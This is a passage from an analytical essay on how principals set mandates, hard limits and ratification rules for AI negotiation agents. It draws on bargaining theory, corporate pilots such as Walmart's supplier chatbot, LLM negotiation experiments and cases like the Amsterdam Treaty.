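The damage also grows with the number of limits. If a contract has ten terms, and 90% of suppliers could meet the limit on each, only about 35% can meet all ten, assuming a supplier's ability to meet one limit is unrelated to its ability to meet the others.

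### Knowing what the principal values

A limit set in points protects the principal only if the points reflect what the principal values. If A's principal actually values issue one at 30 and issue two at 70, the trade that looked like it was worth 80 points is worth only 30. Half of every issue would have been worth 50, and it is worth at least that much whatever the principal's values are. Limits on each issue therefore protect a principal who cannot say what matters most, but they also rule out some beneficial trades.

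A short conversation may not tell a delegate enough to set the points. In Anthropic's Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, agents put pairs of books in the same order as their owners only 61% of the time. If A's delegate identified the more valuable issue at that rate, and always gave up the other one to get it, A could expect

0.61 × 80 + 0.39 × 20 = 56.6 points,

against 50 for halving both issues and 80 for certain knowledge.

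A delegate with a good sense of its principal's taste can still lack a crucial fact. In Project Deal, where the interviews took less than ten minutes, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already had.

Companies can often put a price on terms more easily than book lovers can. For example, they can calculate what a month's credit or a longer warranty costs them. For terms like these, a limit on the package as a whole makes sense. Separate hard limits suit terms that the principal cannot price or would not give up at any price, such as safety standards and legal duties.

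### Two designs for business

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes a design for negotiations between companies in which the delegate may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals, but needs approval to agree to prices, volumes, exclusivity or binding language. A purchasing agent might have permission to discuss prices from $50,000 to $60,000, and would have to consult its principal if the supplier asked for $62,000. This mandate has zero width despite the price range, because width counts only the deals a delegate may accept, and the range covers only what it may discuss.

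Software checks each draft message before it goes out. A draft that says "We're exploring options" may pass. If the software finds binding language, such as "We commit to ordering 500 units by Friday," it rewrites the draft in tentative terms and asks for approval. It also asks for approval if a draft goes beyond the permitted range.

The delegate must also gather enough information before it bargains. In an example about hiring a software developer, it has to learn 8 of 11 facts, such as the candidate's start date and right to work, before it discusses pay. The hiring manager has allowed $80,000 to $100,000 but the candidate asks for $105,000, so the delegate gives the manager three options: offer $100,000, seek a larger budget or keep looking.

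This design protects the principal from unwanted commitments, but it can weaken the principal's bargaining position. When a supplier asks for $65,000, Zhao and Li suggest that the delegate reveal the approved range of $50,000 to $60,000 and offer either to stay within it or to seek approval for more. The supplier then has little reason to accept less than $60,000 and some reason to hold out for more. To gain leverage from a limit, a buyer has to present it as final and perhaps prove it, for example with a digitally signed mandate. Zhao and Li propose ways of testing GAIA but report no trials, so it is useful as a model for drafting mandates, but the paper gives no evidence of its effect on prices.

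Walmart lets a chatbot from Pactum close deals with suppliers. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart turned to the chatbot because hiring people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in.

Before the negotiations, human buyers chose the suppliers and wrote practice scenarios, which became structured scripts for the chatbot. The mandate allowed trades between issues, as Walmart could offer some suppliers a chance to sell more products or larger volumes in return for lower prices. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, published by the supply-chain trade association ASCM, describes precise limits on what the chatbot may concede, with guidelines on payment, termination and business growth.

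*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three stages of autonomy. At the least autonomous stage, software drafts contracts and flags risks, but people negotiate. At the middle stage, software can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. The shipping company Maersk is at this stage because an expert there approves the final agreement. Walmart is at the most autonomous stage, and its software settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

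### What the savings figures can show

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to its first pilot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, or about 57; the goal was 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending under negotiation and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

Later figures are higher but harder to trace. ASCM, citing Forbes, says the chatbot reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives the same 3% and attributes it to Pactum, the chatbot's vendor. Both reports may well come from Pactum, which has an obvious interest in a high number.

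None of these figures has a comparison group, such as similar suppliers who negotiated with a person or with a chatbot that had wider limits. It is also unclear from the figures why 36% of pilot suppliers did not reach a deal. Some may have had nothing Walmart wanted, while others may have offered terms that Walmart would have liked but the limits ruled out. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, reports savings but also difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers, which a savings percentage does not measure.

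Failed talks probably did Walmart little harm, since it could presumably go on buying under the old standard terms. A company in that position can set tight limits on its agent. The same limits would be too risky for a manufacturer that needs a scarce part from its only supplier, because failed talks could leave it without the part.

### Tone, models and numbers

Company figures do not separate the effect of the mandate from other factors. Project Deal comes closer because Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same 69 people and belongings. The 186 deals came from the one market whose trades participants carried out. In that market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

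Participants gave their agents very different orders. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler," while another asked the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic found that aggressive orders had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices sellers got or buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the $6.

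These results do not establish that numbers affect the outcome and tone does not. Anthropic did not assign the instructions or the asking prices at random, and people who asked for more may have owned better things. The median price was also only $12, so a real effect of tone of a dollar or so could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic did assign the models at random in the mixed markets, so the evidence about their effect is stronger. Across all four markets, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

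Other evidence suggests that tone can matter. PYMNTS describes a competition led by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent told that only winning mattered. Entrants were competing to write the best instructions, so they probably tried more extreme and more detailed ones than Anthropic's employees gave in a short interview.

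A principal can also change the numbers a delegate uses to judge an offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

The principal's main setting was patience. Each agent multiplied its profit by its discount factor (0.9, 0.7 or 0.4) for every round that passed. At 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed one round later counts as 90, and at 0.4 it counts as 40. Both agents knew both factors. An agent that loses less from waiting can hold out longer, so in theory it should get a better deal.

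It did, but the agents split the joint profit more evenly than theory predicts. With the buyer at 0.9 and the seller at 0.4, the buyer took 71% on average, compared with about 91% in theory. With the buyer at 0.4 and the seller at 0.9, the buyer took 40%, compared with about 13% in theory.

Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of the division, though it explained only about 14% of the total variation. Their main experimental conditions together explained 15%, and patience accounted for 90% of that. Much else depended on the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's share was 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 91% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

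The patience setting need not match how much the principal would actually lose by waiting. AI agents exchange offers in seconds, so a principal who would lose a lot from a week's delay can still tell the agent to bargain patiently. Schelling noticed that a delegate whose incentives differ from the principal's can bargain harder, and a patience setting gives an AI agent such an incentive. For sellers whose true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better when the setting was 0.9.

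Buyers had no such simple rule. Even when the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more with a less patient setting. Liang and Xu kept the other side's patience fixed at 0.9 in these comparisons, so they did not test what happens when both principals choose their settings strategically. That could bring back the problem of both sides holding out.

### When agents accept deals worse than none

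Liang and Xu gave every agent one hard limit, which was to reject any contract on which it expected to lose money. Reaching no agreement was worth zero, so accepting a loss was always worse than walking away. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the strongest models never accepted such a contract, the middle group did in 0.6% of cases, and the weakest group did in 19.2%.

Nearly all the failures came from two older models that do not reason step by step before they answer. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in loss-making deals 36% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B's 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in the weakest group that can reason this way, had a rate of 2.9%. When strong models from different companies faced each other, 3 of 1,440 deals still lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

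Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers, probably because their limit was harder to calculate. A seller's goods cost 30 each to produce, so for an order of 40 the seller only had to check that the payment was at least 1,200. The buyer could resell each unit for 60, but did not know how many customers would come. When demand averages 40 and varies by about 10 either way, a buyer who orders 40 can expect to sell about 36 and take in about 2,160. An agent that multiplied 40 by 60 would expect 2,400. It would therefore expect a profit of 100 from a contract at 2,300, when it should expect a loss of 140.

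A hard limit is safer as a plain number than as a formula, and safest when ordinary software does the arithmetic. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for both parties when companies use weaker models, and lighter monitoring for stronger ones. Such a check catches a bad contract whether the agent miscalculated or ignored the instruction.

### Choosing the width

The same experiment shows that a wide mandate can work well. Every agent could accept any profitable contract, and a contract profitable to both sides always existed. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal. The agents took about three rounds, although in theory they needed little more than one. Liang and Xu suggest capping the number of rounds and setting a rule for referring stalled talks to a person. A principal who wants only protection can give a similarly wide mandate, with one hard limit, the reservation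 value, on the whole package and separate limits for the few terms that money cannot make up for.

Limits should be narrower where the principal knows the market. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the company's customers can set different limits by region, product category or business unit. A retailer with years of price data on cardboard boxes could set a tight ceiling for boxes and a looser one for specialised machinery.

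Companies with thousands of similar negotiations can also compare different limits by experiment. A seller with a reservation value of 60 could give half of its delegates, chosen at random, a floor of 60 and the other half a floor of 75. Suppose each group conducts 100 negotiations. The delegates with the floor of 60 make 90 sales at an average price of 78, for a total gain of 90 × 18 = 1,620. Those with the floor of 75 make 70 sales at an average of 84, for a total gain of 70 × 24 = 1,680. The narrower mandate, with the floor of 75, gains slightly more despite 20 fewer sales. If its average price had been 82, its total would have been 1,540, less than the wider mandate's.

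In both cases the narrow mandate has the higher average price, partly because it blocks the lowest-priced sales. Similarly, when a buyer tightens its limits, its average savings per completed deal can rise even as its total savings fall.

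## Approval after the deal: what ratification adds

To write a mandate, a principal has to decide in advance which deals are good enough. Ratification lets the approver judge a finished deal and consider things nobody foresaw, but the counterpart has to bargain without being certain that the deal will stand.

The effect on the price depends on what the counterpart expects the approver to do. In the earlier example, the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay 100. Suppose both know these figures and would normally split the difference at 80, but the seller is now a company whose board must approve the sale, and everyone knows that the board rejects any price under 84. The board would reject a deal at 80, so the buyer and the company's delegate agree on 84, as they would if the delegate had a floor of 84.

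The board in this example never has to reject anything. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, describe the same effect in politics. A proposer who knows exactly what a veto holder will accept makes an acceptable proposal, so no veto occurs, but the veto holder's wishes still affect the result. An approver who has passed every deal may therefore have had a lot of influence or none.

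### When nobody knows what the approver wants

A delegate knows its own minimum. If that minimum is 84 and the buyer offers 80, the delegate refuses and the buyer can raise the offer. But if neither of them knows the board's minimum, they may agree on 80 and learn a week later that the board has refused, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

A buyer can reduce this risk by paying more. Suppose the buyer thinks the board will accept 80 with probability *q* and will otherwise insist on a higher price *H*. Suppose also that a refusal ends the talks. A deal at 80 is then worth 20*q* to the buyer on average, and a deal at *H* is worth 100 − *H* for certain. The buyer prefers to pay *H* if

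100 − *H* > 20*q*.

If *H* is 84, the buyer pays 84 when *q*, the chance that the board would accept 80, is below 80%. Doubt about the board can therefore raise the price even when the board would have approved 80. If *H* is 94, the buyer pays 94 only when *q* is below 30%. With *H* at 94 and *q* at 50%, the buyer tries 80 and half of these deals fail. The seller's expected gain is then 10, half of what it would have been without a board.

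A seller can also do better on average even if some deals fail. If the board's minimum is 86 with 90% probability and 99 otherwise, the buyer does best to offer 86. One deal in ten fails, but the seller's expected gain is 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, compared with 20 from a certain sale at 80.

In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) used a formal version of Putnam's theory to show that when negotiators know what their own side will approve but the other side does not, needing approval may or may not strengthen them, but it does not make approval hard to obtain. If negotiators in the model are unsure what their own side will approve, approval may fail, although they may still expect to gain more than they would without the approval requirement.

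Asking the approver what it would accept before making the deal may not work, as Kibris (2010) explains in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*. In her model, two executives negotiate an agreement that a parliament must approve, and only the parliament knows what it would accept. It can talk to its executive publicly and without penalty for exaggerating, so a parliament that wants better terms has reason to overstate its demands. Under certain assumptions, the executive learns nothing from what the parliament says. If a delegate asks a manager for the lowest acceptable price, the manager has the same reason to say 84 when 78 would do.

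Kibris also finds that a parliament with tougher views than its executive prefers a risk-averse executive. Risk-averse bargainers usually get worse terms because they settle sooner. But here the risk is that the parliament will reject the deal, so a risk-averse executive has reason to hold out for terms the parliament is more likely to pass.

### When the approver is the person the delegate serves

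The board strengthened the seller because the board's minimum was well above 60. Someone who sells a bicycle through an AI delegate usually has no board, so they approve the deal themselves. By then, they can only take that deal or have none.

The main objection to using ratification for bargaining power with AI delegates is that the owner does better by approving any price above their reservation value than by rejecting it. If that value is 60, approving a price of 80 brings a gain of 20 and rejecting it brings nothing, so a buyer who understands this can ignore a warning that the owner will refuse anything under 84. The owner's right to reject a deal does prevent a sale at 55, but so would giving the delegate a floor of 60.

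The objection does not affect the other reason for approval, which is to catch mistakes. Cardona and Ponsatí (2015), in *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations*, compared giving a representative full authority with holding a vote on the finished deal. They found that most members of a group prefer full authority if the group can freely choose its representative or set the majority needed for approval. Most prefer a vote on the deal only when the group lacks that flexibility or the representative is unreliable enough.

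Unlike most people who delegate, the owner of an AI agent can choose its instructions almost at will, which favours a mandate, but may not be able to rely on it to follow them, which favours approval.

### What makes a refusal believable

An approver whose interests differ from the delegate's can make a refusal of 80 believable. Kibris gives the example of a lawyer who negotiates a settlement that the client must approve. A lawyer who earns a share of the award may want to settle early to avoid preparing for trial, and the client may refuse terms the lawyer would accept. The other side then has to satisfy the client. An AI delegate has no trial to prepare for, but a company can require approval from someone with a personal stake in the price, such as a sales director whose bonus depends on profit margins.

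A voting rule can have a similar effect, because a deal that most committee members like may still fall short of the votes it needs.

A reputation for refusing can benefit an owner who sells often. Refusing 80 costs the owner 20 today. If the refusal raises the price of every later sale by 4, and later gains count as much as present ones, it pays off after more than five later sales. If each sale counts only *d* times as much as the one before it, the later gains add up to 4*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 20 only if *d* is above 5/6. A wholesaler with weekly sales could easily meet this condition, unlike someone selling a single bicycle, but even the wholesaler gains only if later buyers hear about the refusal.

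Approval can also burden the approver, but this raises the price only if the burden falls on low-priced deals alone. If reading and signing a contract takes time worth 5, the owner's minimum rises from 60 to 65, but the owner would still approve 80 and be 5 worse off. Suppose instead that a manager must defend any price under 84 before head office, and finds this as unpleasant as losing 25. Approving 80 would leave the manager with 20 − 25 = −5, so the manager refuses. At 84 there is nothing to defend, and the manager approves. The requirement to defend low prices has the same effect as the bet in Schelling's house example, and a company can impose it far more easily than a private owner can.

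All these methods carry the same risk as a narrow mandate, because the manager who fears head office will also turn down a buyer who can pay only 82.

### Asking for more after the deal

If the owner rejects a deal at 80, the delegate can go back and say that the owner wants 84. A buyer who did not expect this may well agree, since 84 is still far below 100. But buyers who expect a second request will offer less at first to leave room for it.

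Suppose a buyer is prepared to pay 80 on average and believes that half of all sellers approve the first deal, while the other half come back and demand 8 more. The buyer therefore offers at most 76 at first. Sellers who approve at once get 76, and those who come back get 84. The average is still 80, so sellers as a group gain nothing from the practice, and the talks take longer. In general, if a share *s* of sellers ask for *D* more, the buyer's highest first offer falls to 80 − *sD*.

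A seller who would approve a deal at once still gets a lower offer, because other sellers use approval to demand more and the buyer holds something back in case this one does too. Such a seller would do better with a delegate that has full authority to close, provided the buyer knows it, because the buyer can then safely make a best offer. For the same reason, a seller who keeps the right of approval may want to promise to accept or reject the deal as a whole and to end the negotiation after a refusal. But this promise makes it even harder to refuse 80, since the seller would lose the sale.

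### A committee of five managers

Five managers must vote on a sale by their company. The goods are worth 60 to the company, but the managers want different profit margins, and the lowest prices they would vote for are 62, 70, 78, 84 and 90. Everyone knows these figures and the most the buyer would pay. The delegate and the buyer split the difference if that price would pass the vote, and otherwise settle on the lowest price that would.

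| Rule | Yes votes needed | Lowest price that passes | Result if the buyer would pay 100 | Result if the buyer would pay 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 84 | 84 | No deal |
| Unanimity | 5 | 90 | 90 | No deal |

If the buyer will pay up to 100, the midpoint is 80, and three of the five managers will vote for it. Majority approval therefore leaves the price at 80, while stricter rules raise it to 84 or 90. If the buyer will pay only up to 82, the midpoint is 71, which only two managers would accept. Majority approval then raises the price to 78, and the stricter rules prevent a sale, even though three managers would have sold at 80.

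Only one manager's minimum matters under each rule. With majority approval, it is the third lowest, 78, so the result would be the same whether the toughest manager demanded 90 or 190. With unanimity, it is the toughest manager's minimum. The delegate therefore needs to know only one figure, but the manager who can supply it has the most to gain from exaggerating it.

The company may have to choose its rule before it knows the buyer. Majority, four-fifths and unanimous approval then act like price floors of 78, 84 and 90. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 100. By the earlier calculation for a floor that only rules out lower prices, the company's expected gain is 10 under majority approval, 9.6 under the four-fifths rule and 7.5 under unanimity, compared with 10 if there were no vote. Only 55%, 40% and 25% of possible sales go through, respectively.

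Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, found a similar trade-off for large groups that bargain through an agent. A group that requires more than a simple majority for approval may win a larger share of the gains, but it also risks having a minority reject a deal that benefits the group.

### When members receive different shares

All five managers were voting on the same price. In many groups, members get different things from a deal, and the counterpart can try to win over just enough of them to get it approved. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, modelled two groups that divide a fixed sum, each with its own approval rule. In their model, a group's total share rises with the size of the majority it requires.

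In the University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, Sethi uses a treaty between the United States and Canada to show why a stricter approval rule can force the other side to offer more. If a simple majority in the Senate were enough, Canada could propose a deal that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. Under the actual two-thirds rule, it has to attract votes from 34. Similarly, if each of five managers would vote for any deal that brought their department at least 4, a buyer would have to give up 12 under majority approval, 16 under a four-fifths rule and 20 under unanimity. These figures are only a rough guide, because the amount that members hold out for may depend on the rule.

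Sethi and Yoo also found that a group gets less if it lets a few of its members shape the proposals. The others know they will never get to craft a deal that favours them, so they settle for less. Sethi and Yoo's example is the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States received more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more from the Colorado, which mostly supplied farmers in California. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to a committee chaired by a Texan. That may have helped Mexico make offers at California's expense, but the treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how much Mexico could gain this way.

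Group size did not affect the group's total in the published model, but smaller groups got more in an earlier version by Sethi and Yoo. A larger required majority helped in both versions.

### An approver who can wait for a better deal

In the committee example, the managers compared each price with having no deal. Humphreys argues that most models of ratification likewise assume that the alternative to a deal is no deal, and that this assumption often fails because a rejection can reopen the talks. In his own model, two negotiators take turns making offers. If one accepts the other's offer, a third player, the ratifier, can approve it or send everyone into another round. All three prefer any deal to none and dislike delay.

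In this setting the ratifier would approve any possible deal if it were the last chance, so Putnam's win-sets cannot explain any effect of ratification. She can still change the result by rejecting an offer when she would rather wait one round for the other negotiator's offer. Both negotiators foresee this and adjust, which usually benefits the one whose offers she prefers. They never have to wait, because they know exactly what she will accept.

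A variant of the bicycle sale gives a sense of how large the effect can be. The buyer and the seller's delegate divide the gain of 40, and the buyer makes the first offer. Each values a gain one round later at 90% of the same gain now. Without a ratifier, the standard result for alternating offers gives the seller's side

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 47%,

or a price of about 79. Now add an approver who receives a small commission on the seller's gain and values a gain one round later at 99%. In Humphreys' model, the buyer must bargain as if directly with the approver. The seller's share becomes

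0.99 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 91%,

and the price rises to about 96. The commission can be tiny, since the approver is only comparing a commission now with a slightly larger one later.

The effect disappears if the approver receives nothing from the sale, because she has no reason to wait for a better price. It also disappears if she is no more patient than the delegate. This partly answers the objection about sole owners. An owner's approval could raise the price if the owner were more patient than the delegate and the buyer knew that a refusal would lead to further talks. But the owner could instruct an AI delegate to be more patient, and would then gain nothing further from the right to approve.

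The approver's preferences also matter. Humphreys finds that a negotiator benefits from an approver with extreme views on the issue in dispute, and from one who shares the negotiator's views on issues where the two sides agree. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about price but both want delivery in May. An approver on the seller's side who wants a higher price strengthens the seller. If that approver wants delivery in August, the buyer can win approval by agreeing to the later date instead of paying more, and the seller gets a delivery date that neither negotiator wanted.

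### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is largely about what happens after a rejection. In the models of Iida and of Haller and Holden, a refusal can lose a good deal, while in Humphreys' model nobody loses a deal because everyone knows everyone else's preferences and the talks can always continue. The risk of failure therefore matters more for a seller whose buyers go elsewhere after one refusal. Humphreys' model is the better guide for a seller in long talks with a supplier or customer who has nowhere else to go.

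Humphreys' findings about the division of a fixed sum seem to contradict Sethi and Yoo's because the two models give ratifiers different stakes. Humphreys finds that a ratifier who gets nothing from either negotiator's offer makes no difference if each person cares only about their own share. Sethi and Yoo find that the approval rule makes a large difference, but the voters in their model receive shares, and the other group has to win their votes.

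Those voters may also influence later proposals. Humphreys showed that the effects attributed to ratification in an older model by Jongryn Mo disappeared when the approvers had no chance of becoming negotiators themselves. Something similar could be happening in Sethi and Yoo's model, where members who cannot shape proposals settle for less. If so, a company could strengthen its delegate by letting its approvers help shape later offers in addition to voting on deals.

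Approval can also make bargaining less harsh. *On the strategic use of representative democracy in international agreements* (Rota-Graziosi, 2006) describes such a case. One country provides a public good that also benefits its neighbour, and the neighbour can pay for more of it. Before the talks, voters in each country decide who will represent them. Both countries choose representatives who care less about public spending than the typical voter and who keep their posts even if the talks fail. Each country does this to get better terms, but their combined choices eliminate the gains from cooperation.

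Rota-Graziosi finds that requiring both countries to hold a referendum on the finished treaty reduces the damage done by sending deliberately tough negotiators. Principals who use tough AI delegates might likewise do better if they made the delegates somewhat less tough and relied instead on ordinary approval by both principals. The requirement has to bind both sides, because otherwise either could try to use it to its own advantage.

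### The Amsterdam Treaty

The 15 member states of the European Union negotiated the Amsterdam Treaty in 1996 and 1997, and each had to get it approved at home. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) uses the treaty to test whether a reluctant parliament helps a government in such talks. The rules for approval varied greatly. The United Kingdom and Portugal needed simple majorities in parliament, Germany needed two-thirds in both chambers, and Denmark needed five-sixths or a referendum.

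Hug and König listed 79 issues in the draft treaty and recorded each government's position on them from European Parliament documents. For the national parliaments, they relied on a survey of voters, taking the average views of each party's supporters as the party's position. They then used each country's approval rule to work out which party's votes would be decisive. They could do this for six broad areas, such as employment and foreign policy.

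Governments dropped 39 of the 79 proposals. They dropped most in the areas where many governments preferred the status quo. On new policies, such as energy and tourism, 14 of the 15 governments preferred the existing arrangements to the draft, and eight of the nine proposals were dropped.

Hug and König then measured how much closer the final treaty was to each government's wishes than the draft had been. One point means that one issue moved all the way from what the government opposed to what it wanted. The table gives the estimated gain for each area in which the government, the decisive party in parliament or both preferred no change.

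| Who preferred no change | Estimated gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Government and parliament | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Government only | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Parliament only | 5.7 | 2.1 |

They concluded that approval requirements at home do affect international bargaining. The last row is the most interesting for Schelling's theory because it covers areas where the government was willing to go further than its parliament. A parliament helped about as much whether or not it agreed with its government. The 11.6 in the first row is almost exactly the sum of the 5.9 and 5.7 in the other two, so that row adds little.

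These figures are uncertain, though, because they come from only 15 countries and have large standard errors. Hug and König also had to treat all issues as equally important, since they had no data on how much each government cared about them. A government that gave way on a minor issue to win on a vital one would therefore appear to have gained nothing.

The method also favours governments that disliked the draft, because they gained whenever a proposal was dropped, no matter who had objected to it. Denmark gained the most, at 31.5 points, as its strict approval rule would suggest. But the United Kingdom, which needed only a simple majority, came second with 28.3. Both governments had preferred the existing arrangements to the draft as a whole.

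König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, returned to the same negotiations and added institutional and procedural issues. They simulated bargaining between pairs of participants, assuming that countries were more patient if their parliaments were reluctant in more areas. The simulations that came closest to the real treaty were those that included the country with the most reluctant parliament, which was Finland for the substantive issues and Denmark for the rest. König and Slapin suggest that such a parliament may be a greater source of power than the right to make the first proposal.

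This supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. König and Slapin assumed that a reluctant parliament makes a government more patient and therefore more powerful, so they tested only whether that assumption fits the result. They also point out that Denmark's position was the closest to the final treaty. In Hug and König's figures for the 79 issues, however, the Netherlands was just as close, at a distance of 18.6 to Denmark's 18.8. The Dutch needed only simple majorities to ratify, although they chaired the final talks. A country can also end up close to the result because it wanted what most others wanted.

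König and Slapin found limits to the benefit. Governments that differed moderately from a reluctant parliament did best and those that differed greatly did poorly, but only a handful of cases fit either description.

All 15 states approved the treaty, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval fails. The previous treaty, signed at Maastricht, had been difficult to get approved, and governments were careful to avoid a repeat. They settled for a smaller treaty, giving up proposals that many of them wanted in order to be sure of approval at home, much as a buyer might pay 84 to be sure of a doubtful board's approval.

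### Turkey's vote on American troops

In early 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south. It negotiated an agreement with the Turkish government to send 62,000 troops through south-eastern Turkey. On March 1 the Turkish parliament voted the agreement down. According to Kibris, the majority objected to the number of troops, the weak guarantees about the future of the Iraqi Kurds and the low compensation for Turkey's expected economic losses.

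Hardly anyone had expected this. Turkish ports were ready, and American ships with 35,000 soldiers on board were waiting off the coast. The United States had to change its war plans at the last minute. Some commentators believe this made the campaign much more costly. The Turkish government tried to limit the damage by talking of a second parliamentary vote on the agreement.

The negotiators did have some evidence about what parliament would accept. On February 6 it had allowed American advance teams into the country to modernise ports and airports. Deniz Bölükbaşı, who led the Turkish negotiators, later wrote that this vote had misled both sides into thinking parliament would approve the rest. A delegate could make the same mistake by assuming that a manager who agreed to a free trial will also sign the full contract.

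The episode shows how much an unexpected refusal can harm the counterpart, but not whether parliament's power to refuse improved Turkey's bargaining position beforehand. The American offer might have been worse if parliament had had no vote. Kibris also chose her cases because ratification failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Her other cases include the American Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles and the Danish parliament's rejection of the Single European Act in 1986.

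There is evidence against trusting negotiators to know their own side. Kibris quotes the sociologist Peter Evans, who reviewed a set of case studies based on Putnam's theory and found that leaders were often wrong about what they could get approved at home. Evans saw no evidence that they judged their own side much better than the other side, although Putnam had expected them to.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

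Putnam opened his article with a case in which approval at home did not set the two sides against each other. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output. Japanese Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. US President Jimmy Carter agreed to end the domestic oil price controls that had encouraged Americans to import too much oil.

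Each promise faced strong opposition at home, yet the governments carried out nearly all of them. Putnam's explanation is that a powerful minority within each of the three governments already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but this minority could not get it adopted on its own. Schmidt acted as if he were giving way reluctantly, but his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured. American negotiators even invited other countries to put more pressure on the United States over oil.

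These negotiators used the other side's demands to win approval at home, whereas Schelling's use opposition at home to win concessions from the other side. Similarly, a company's purchasing manager who has long wanted to pay suppliers faster may find it easier to persuade the finance department when a supplier offers a discount in return. An AI delegate that treats its approvers only as a reason to refuse would miss such a deal, and so would one whose mandate ruled out faster payment.

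Putnam's evidence for the Bonn case comes from a detailed history of the talks, and he admits that it is hard to prove what the governments would have done without a summit. Even after the agreement, opponents in Congress continued to block the change in oil prices, which was one of the central promises. Carter was able to keep it only by using his administrative powers in April 1979 to phase out price controls without their approval.

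## Whether the other side can see and believe the limit

A government negotiating with Denmark can look up how Denmark approves treaties and safely assume that the rules will not change during the talks. But someone buying a bicycle from a seller's AI delegate cannot see the delegate's instructions, which are in the seller's private account, and the seller can rewrite them at any time.

### What a hidden limit does

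Suppose again that the seller's reservation value is 60, the buyer's is 100, and the two sides would normally settle on 80, but the seller sets a floor of 84. If the buyer knows about the floor and believes it, the price rises to 84 and the seller gains 24 instead of 20. If the floor is hidden, some buyers will offer more after the delegate refuses 80 and others will leave.

If a share *m* of buyers raise their offer to 84 and the rest leave, the seller's expected gain is 24*m*. Accepting 80 gains 20, so the hidden floor is better only if *m* is above 5/6. Even then the hidden floor adds nothing, because a delegate with a floor of 60 could also refuse 80 at first and still accept it if the buyer began to leave.

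### Three conditions for leverage

A limit changes what the counterpart offers only if the counterpart can do three things:

- **Observe it.** The counterpart learns that the limit exists and where it lies.
- **Verify it.** The counterpart can check the limit against evidence that the principal could not easily fake.
- **Expect it to last.** The counterpart believes that nobody will change the limit before the talks end.

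A limit can be firm, known to the other side, and verifiable, but any one of these can be missing while the others hold. If the seller leaves a sealed letter with a notary that fixes the floor at 84, the limit is firm and the notary could prove it, but the buyer hasn't seen it. If the delegate announces a floor of 84, the buyer has heard of it but cannot check it. A shop's "no discounts" sign is visible and genuine, but it has little effect if customers know that the manager makes exceptions.

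### When everyone can see the contracts

Economists study these conditions in models of strategic delegation. A principal signs a contract that ties the delegate's pay to the result, and the delegate then plays the game in the principal's place. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) assumed that every player knows all the contracts. They showed that any Pareto optimal outcome, one where no player can gain without another losing, can then become the only equilibrium free of empty threats.

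In the bicycle sale, every price from 60 to 100 is Pareto optimal. Suppose the seller pays its delegate only for a price of at least 88, and the buyer pays its delegate only for a price of at most 88. Both delegates can see that 88 is the only price at which both get paid, so they agree on it. Contracts that used 65 instead of 88 would work equally well. Visible contracts can thus sustain a deal, but we cannot predict from this result which side the deal will favour.

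The result depends on the contracts being common knowledge. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) point out in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that results in this line of research also require that nobody can change the contracts later. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* likewise treats a delegate as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible.

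### When the other side cannot see the contract

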